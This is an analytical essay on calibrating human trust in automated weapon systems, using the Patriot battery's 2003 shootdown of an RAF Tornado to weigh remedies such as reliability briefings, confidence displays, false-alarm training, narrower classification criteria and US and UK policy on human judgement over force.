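In *Trust in automation* (2004), the industrial engineers Lee and See describe two properties that trust can lack even when it is well calibrated on average. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment ("functional" and "temporal" specificity) or to the system as a whole.

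Under the invented error rates from the Bayes' rule calculation, Patriot's ballistic missile label would be right 68 per cent of the time in a war like that of 2003 and 97 per cent in a war with far more missiles. The anti-radiation missile label would be right about 2 per cent of the time. A crew whose trust in every label stays between 75 and 85 per cent has poor resolution, because its trust varies by only 10 percentage points while the labels' reliability varies by 95. A crew with good functional specificity would trust the ballistic missile label much more than the anti-radiation one, and a crew with good temporal specificity would trust both labels less when a group of friendly jets was due home.

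Lee and See write that trust can rest on a system's record, on how it works, or on what its designers built it for. The crew that shot down the Tornado had reason to trust the system's record, since their battery had hit a ballistic missile the day before. How the system worked and what it was built for gave reasons for doubt. The software relied partly on a missing IFF reply to label a target an anti-radiation missile, and its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, not for large numbers of returning jets. Lee and See also report that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, which may explain why Echo Battery's officers stopped believing their screen within a day of Nathan White's death.

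### Measuring reliance

Asking operators how much they trust a system is a poor way to measure whether their trust matches its reliability. In the experiment by the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, USAARL, aviators' answers did not predict how much they used the automation. Recruiting sceptics might not help. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4 per cent of an automated system's failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers. They suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust.

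A more useful measure compares how often operators follow the system when it is right with how often they follow it when it is wrong. In Skitka's flight simulator, students responded correctly to at least 94 per cent of the events that the aid handled correctly, and obeyed 65 per cent of its false instructions. The gap is about 29 percentage points, compared with zero for a student who always obeyed the aid.

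An operator's overall rate of agreement with an aid can be a misleading measure of whether his trust matches its reliability. If an aid is right 80 per cent of the time and there are only two possible answers, an operator who follows it in a random 80 per cent of cases looks well calibrated but will be right only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). He would do better by always following it. Knowing the aid's average reliability helps him only if he can also tell which cases to doubt.

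The gap between how often people follow right and wrong advice is an imperfect measure of trust, because a person with sharp eyes can reject bad advice without considering the machine's reliability. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, separated volunteers' ability to identify targets from their response to the device's reliability. The volunteers played soldiers with a simulated friend-or-foe device. In the real version, a unit on the rifle sends a laser query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the target is "unknown" and could be an enemy, a civilian or, as with Patriot's IFF, a friend whose transponder has failed.

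The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell friends from enemies (*sensitivity*) from how much evidence he wants before shooting (*response bias*). They calculated the best possible bias and compared it with what each volunteer did. Let U be an "unknown" signal, F a friend and H an enemy, with C_F and C_M the costs of shooting a friend and sparing an enemy. Leaving civilians aside, the soldier should shoot when what he sees is at least β* times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend, where

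β* = [P(F | U) / P(H | U)] × (C_F / C_M)

If an "unknown" signal means an enemy 80 per cent of the time, and shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, the optimal threshold β* is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A soldier who sees that signal should shoot unless the target's appearance is more than four times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. If his choices imply a threshold of 0.1, he is relying on the signal too much, while a threshold of 1 means he is ignoring it, provided friends and enemies are equally common. Applying this to Patriot would require officers to state how bad each kind of mistake is, which they may not want to do in writing.

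### Telling operators how often the system is right

The volunteers found it hard to work out the device's reliability for themselves. When the experimenters told them the true figure, both their trust and their reliance became more appropriate. This result is the clearest experimental support for any of the remedies, and briefing operators on a system's reliability takes almost no time.

But the experimenters knew the reliability figure because they had set it, whereas nobody knew before the invasion how often Patriot's anti-radiation missile label would be right over Kuwait. An average from U.S. test ranges could have made things worse. An honest briefing would have given a rough estimate and the reasons for it: Iraq was unlikely to fire such missiles, the criteria for the label were broad, and many friendly aircraft would be returning. The estimate would also have needed an expiry date,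 because a crew told that the label is nearly always wrong may ignore a real missile in the next war, or next week if the enemy receives new weapons.

Warnings about the enemy may also counteract a reliability briefing. In another experiment from the same Canadian research programme, volunteers who had read about a general threat were slightly more likely to identify a friendly or neutral figure as hostile. The effect was marginal, but Patriot crews heard a lot about Iraqi missiles and chemical attacks, and apparently little about how their own system could go wrong.

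### Showing confidence and evidence

*Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) examined how to display the reliability figure. One design used an image that degraded as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. The study also compared displays that combined reliability with the friend-or-foe signal and displays that showed them separately. Volunteers distinguished friends from enemies better with the degrading image, and they relied on the system more appropriately when the display combined the two kinds of information. On a Patriot console, the equivalent might be a missile symbol that fades when the classification is doubtful.

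It is hard to decide what should make the symbol fade. A computer can easily calculate how well a track matches the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, but the Tornado's descent did match them, so its symbol might have been bright and solid even though the chance of a real missile was tiny. To be useful, the confidence figure would have to account for how rare such missiles were. If the Patriot crews in the F/A-18 shootdown were looking at a ghost track that flew like a ballistic missile, a confidence display could have misled them in the same way.

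Showing the underlying evidence avoids some of this but takes time. The battery that shot down the Tornado was monitoring up to 50 tracks, and spending five seconds on each would have taken more than four minutes. Showing extra data only for tracks that the computer labels as missiles would be more practical. For example, the display could put the track's speed next to the normal range for that kind of missile. The officer would still have to decide, but she wouldn't have to search for the speed or remember the normal range.

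An Army Research Laboratory report on "transparent" interfaces discusses this trade-off, covering ways to display uncertainty and how transparency affects operators' workload and trust. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, argued that explanations produced offline are poorly suited to urgent work in places such as a battlefield. That seems right for Patriot, where reading a paragraph about the computer's reasoning would have taken time the crew needed to check that reasoning.

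Laboratory results may not carry over to real equipment. The Canadian programme found that changing how its simulated device was activated and gave feedback affected volunteers' trust but generally not their reliance, which is a mildly encouraging sign for carry-over. The researchers also planned a field trial and considered using a 2008 military exercise in Florida, but it was designed to test equipment and offered no direct way to measure people's decisions. They cancelled the trial, so the programme never tested whether a tired crew would behave like the volunteers at a computer.

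### Training on false alarms

Operators also need practice at catching the system's mistakes. In an experiment with 60 simulated command teams of one person and two software agents each, experienced operators accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than inexperienced ones. That supports giving crews more practice, although experience may help for reasons other than better-calibrated trust.

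Patriot trainers have a good idea of which failures to stage. Hawley writes that human factors specialists are very good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with a system, though not when or how often. An instructor could show a crew a returning jet with a dead transponder, a false missile track, and a real missile that looks odd. The training needs to include the real missile because otherwise the crew may learn to hold fire in every strange case.

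Even good practice sessions may distort a crew's expectations. Trainers need many false alarms to teach anything in an afternoon, and soldiers who see half the alarms turn out false may expect the same rate in combat. Hawley also doubts that simulators can prepare people well for extreme situations, when crews most need to intervene. Routine sessions don't always build the necessary skills.

The danger of under-trust depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. Suppose training leads crews to hold fire on 70 per cent of false ballistic missile tracks, but also on 5 per cent of real missiles. With the earlier example's nine missiles and 4.1 false alarms, the training would spare about three friendly aircraft and let through half a missile on average. With 125 missiles and the same number of false alarms, it would still spare about three aircraft but let through about six missiles. Crews could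 avoid much of that loss if the training taught them which tracks to doubt, rather than to doubt every track more.

### Controls that allow partial reliance

Calibrated trust is of limited use to an officer whose controls give her only two choices. She may want the computer to handle a ballistic missile attack but be suspicious of one track. Patriot's automatic mode makes it hard to act on that suspicion because it has few of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points". Aegis allows somewhat finer settings.

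Operators could be given more control through a button that holds fire on a single track for 20 seconds while the system deals with the others, or a setting that requires a second radar to confirm one type of label. An officer should certainly be able to ready a launcher without firing it, which Patriot's automatic mode did not allow on the night White died. But every added setting gives the crew another thing to remember under stress.

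According to Hawley, most guidance on dividing work between people and automation consists of rules of thumb, so designers need to try prototypes with expert operators. Holding tracks one at a time also becomes impossible in a mass attack. If ten missiles arrive together, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each needs over three minutes. Hawley also warns that an operator who supervises too closely may deny the system the freedom it needs.

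Hawley (2007) defined effective supervisory control as soldiers, not the automated system, making the final decisions. He excluded "uncritical acquiescence" to the system's recommendations. By that standard, a better control panel would do little to improve a crew's control if the crew still approved every shot the system recommended.

### Second checks and narrower criteria

Skitka's two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone, so adding a second person may not help by itself. A second check is more likely to catch errors if the checker uses different evidence and commits to an answer before seeing the computer's. On Patriot, one operator could read out a track's speed and height with the computer's label hidden and say what kind of object it seemed to be. Nobody appears to have tested this with Patriot crews. The check might take ten seconds, and the second operator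 would have to stop doing something else.

Crews can get some independent evidence without talking to anyone. According to McCarthy, the Defense Science Board wanted extra protection such as safe return corridors, which are routes where crews can expect friendly aircraft. A corridor still works when a battery has no data link and a jet's transponder isn't working. But damaged aircraft may stray from it, and an enemy who discovers it can use it. Planners also have to take the batteries into account when they place a corridor, which they had not done for the Tornado's route.

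Narrowing the computer's criteria instead raises the system's reliability towards the level of trust that operators already have in it. In the earlier example, planners assumed a one-in-ten chance that Iraq would fire a single anti-radiation missile, and the label was right about 2 per cent of the time. Suppose that narrower criteria prevent 90 per cent of the false labels but also miss 10 per cent of real missiles. The label would then be right about 18 per cent of the time. It would still be unreliable, but operators would have a tenth as many false alarms to catch.

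Narrower criteria take none of the crew's time during an engagement. The risk is an omission error if intelligence about the enemy's weapons is wrong and the computer no longer recognises one of them. Someone also has to update the criteria when the battery moves or the enemy gets a new missile. For Iraq in 2003, where such missiles were so unlikely, narrower criteria seem worthwhile.

### Hawley's conditions and his doubt

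Hawley sets three conditions for the "prudent use" of systems like Patriot. Users must accept that the system can fail, and build trust in it gradually as they learn from experience when to trust it more or less. They also need expertise, which comes from hands-on practice with "tough cases". Finally, the military must develop such systems in cycles, so that what it learns from operators can still change the requirements and the design.

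These are sensible conditions, but Hawley doesn't think meeting them would make people reliable supervisors. After working with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, he writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job. He calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation", because people are bad at staying alert for long periods and at keeping track of a process a machine is running. He borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for systems that still need human help but make it hard for people to give it.

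That makes his demand for expertise harder to meet than it sounds, because an army can't certify that a crew has had enough training if nobody knows how much is enough. The three conditions probably reduce the number of mistakes without making human supervision a dependable safeguard.

His argument about alertness applies less well to the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot crew noticed the symbol, queried the track and acted within about a minute, so they were awake and watching. His point about losing track of the wider situation fits them better. Fatigue may also have mattered at a quarter to three in the morning. An experiment with 22 drone operators suggested that tiredness changed the effects of their trust in a target identification system, although the experimenters struggled to create as large a difference in trust as they wanted.

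If Hawley is right, commanders should prefer remedies that still work when the crew is tired or hurried. Narrower criteria and safe corridors would then be better choices than a warning that someone has to remember at the critical moment.

### Does "appropriate human judgement" require anything?

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic testing, and suitable training and procedures, which must give "sufficient confidence" in the system. In announcing the directive, the department added that people who authorise or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care.

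Most of the adjectives are open to interpretation. An evaluator can establish whether the Army ran a test or wrote a training manual, but not whether a crew's judgement was "appropriate" unless someone has defined the term for that weapon. "Positive human control", the phrase that applied to Patriot for years, was similarly vague.

The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or restricted human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

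The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill does not specify what that judgement would involve. The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. Those duties could do more to calibrate operators' trust than the wording about judgement, because they would produce evidence of how often people catch the machine's mistakes.

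Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticizes the interchangeable use of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised." The distinction matters for Patriot because switching its mode can change which term applies.

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence similarly calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts that people could supervise the weapon live or set its limits in advance. Before a war, the military could narrow the criteria a weapon uses to label an object a missile. This could count as setting limits in advance, and might protect friendly aircraft better than a hurried operator at a console.

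Government experts at the United Nations have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. They were to prepare elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. Drafts from the talks referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The experts work by consensus, so a single country can block a text. No binding treaty on autonomous weapons was in force in early December 2026.

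There is a reasonable case for vague wording, because a single standard for every weapon and situation would be a mistake. During a mass ballistic missile attack, for example, the best policy may be to let the system fire at everything it labels a missile, even though the crew would then add no judgement to individual shots. But the Pentagon could set a standard for each weapon and the conditions in which it expects to use it.

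A test standard for Patriot might require trained crews to fire on no more than 5 per cent of false anti-radiation missile tracks and to engage 98 per cent of real missiles in time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews meet the first requirement, testers would need 59 false tracks with no mistaken shots, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is about 0.05. If crews made one mistake, testers would need 93 false tracks. They would have to mix these with real missile tracks and spread them over many crews, because a crew that has just been fooled will be on its guard.

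Such a test would be expensive, but it would define "appropriate" as a standard that a crew could fail to meet. The results would also have to affect whether the Army fields the weapon. Evaluators found Patriot training inadequate in repeated tests, but the Army kept issuing new software.

### The Tornado crew's minute

The Board of Inquiry's estimate of about one minute allows a rough comparison of the methods. The times below are guesses, except for methods that would have needed no action from the crew.

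| Method | Work before the engagement | Time needed during it |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing on the label's reliability | An estimate of the Iraqi threat | None |
| Practice with false alarms | Several simulator sessions | None to recall it, but some to check the track |
| Speed shown beside the label | New display software | 5 seconds |
| Call to the neighbouring battery | An agreed question and answer | 20 to 30 seconds |
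| Call to battalion headquarters | The same, plus a relay procedure | 45 seconds or more |
| Narrower missile criteria | New settings in the computer | None |

Narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile would have had the best chance of preventing the shootdown. If the Tornado's descent had fallen outside them, no missile symbol would have appeared, and the crew would have needed an order from higher command to fire at an aircraft. Narrower criteria would probably have excluded the descent, since the Board thought they should have been much tighter, but outsiders can't confirm this because the ministry never published the criteria.

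A call to headquarters would probably have taken too long. The neighbouring battery was a better source because it had its own full voice and data links and could have checked its own screen without relaying the question. The crew might have asked whether any friendly aircraft were returning to Ali Al Salem. It is unknown whether the neighbours could have answered correctly, since they were not receiving the Tornado's transponder signal either.

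Checking the target's speed would have been quicker. At 900 km/h, the Tornado would have covered 2.5 km in ten seconds, while a missile at twice the speed of sound would have covered about 6 km. Ten seconds would therefore have been enough to raise serious doubt that the target was a missile, unless the Tornado was flying much faster or the crew also had to consider slower weapons, such as drones that home in on radars. A person probably launched the Patriot missile. If so, the crew could already choose to wait, and more flexible automation would have added little.

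Waiting made sense even at considerable risk to the battery. Suppose the missile label had a 2 per cent chance of being right and a pause had a 50 per cent chance of exposing the mistake. Holding fire would have been better even if the delay guaranteed that a real missile would hit, and even if that hit were ten times as bad as shooting down the Tornado. The crew could have spent half of their minute checking and still had time to fire, but someone would have had to tell them beforehand how doubtful the label was.
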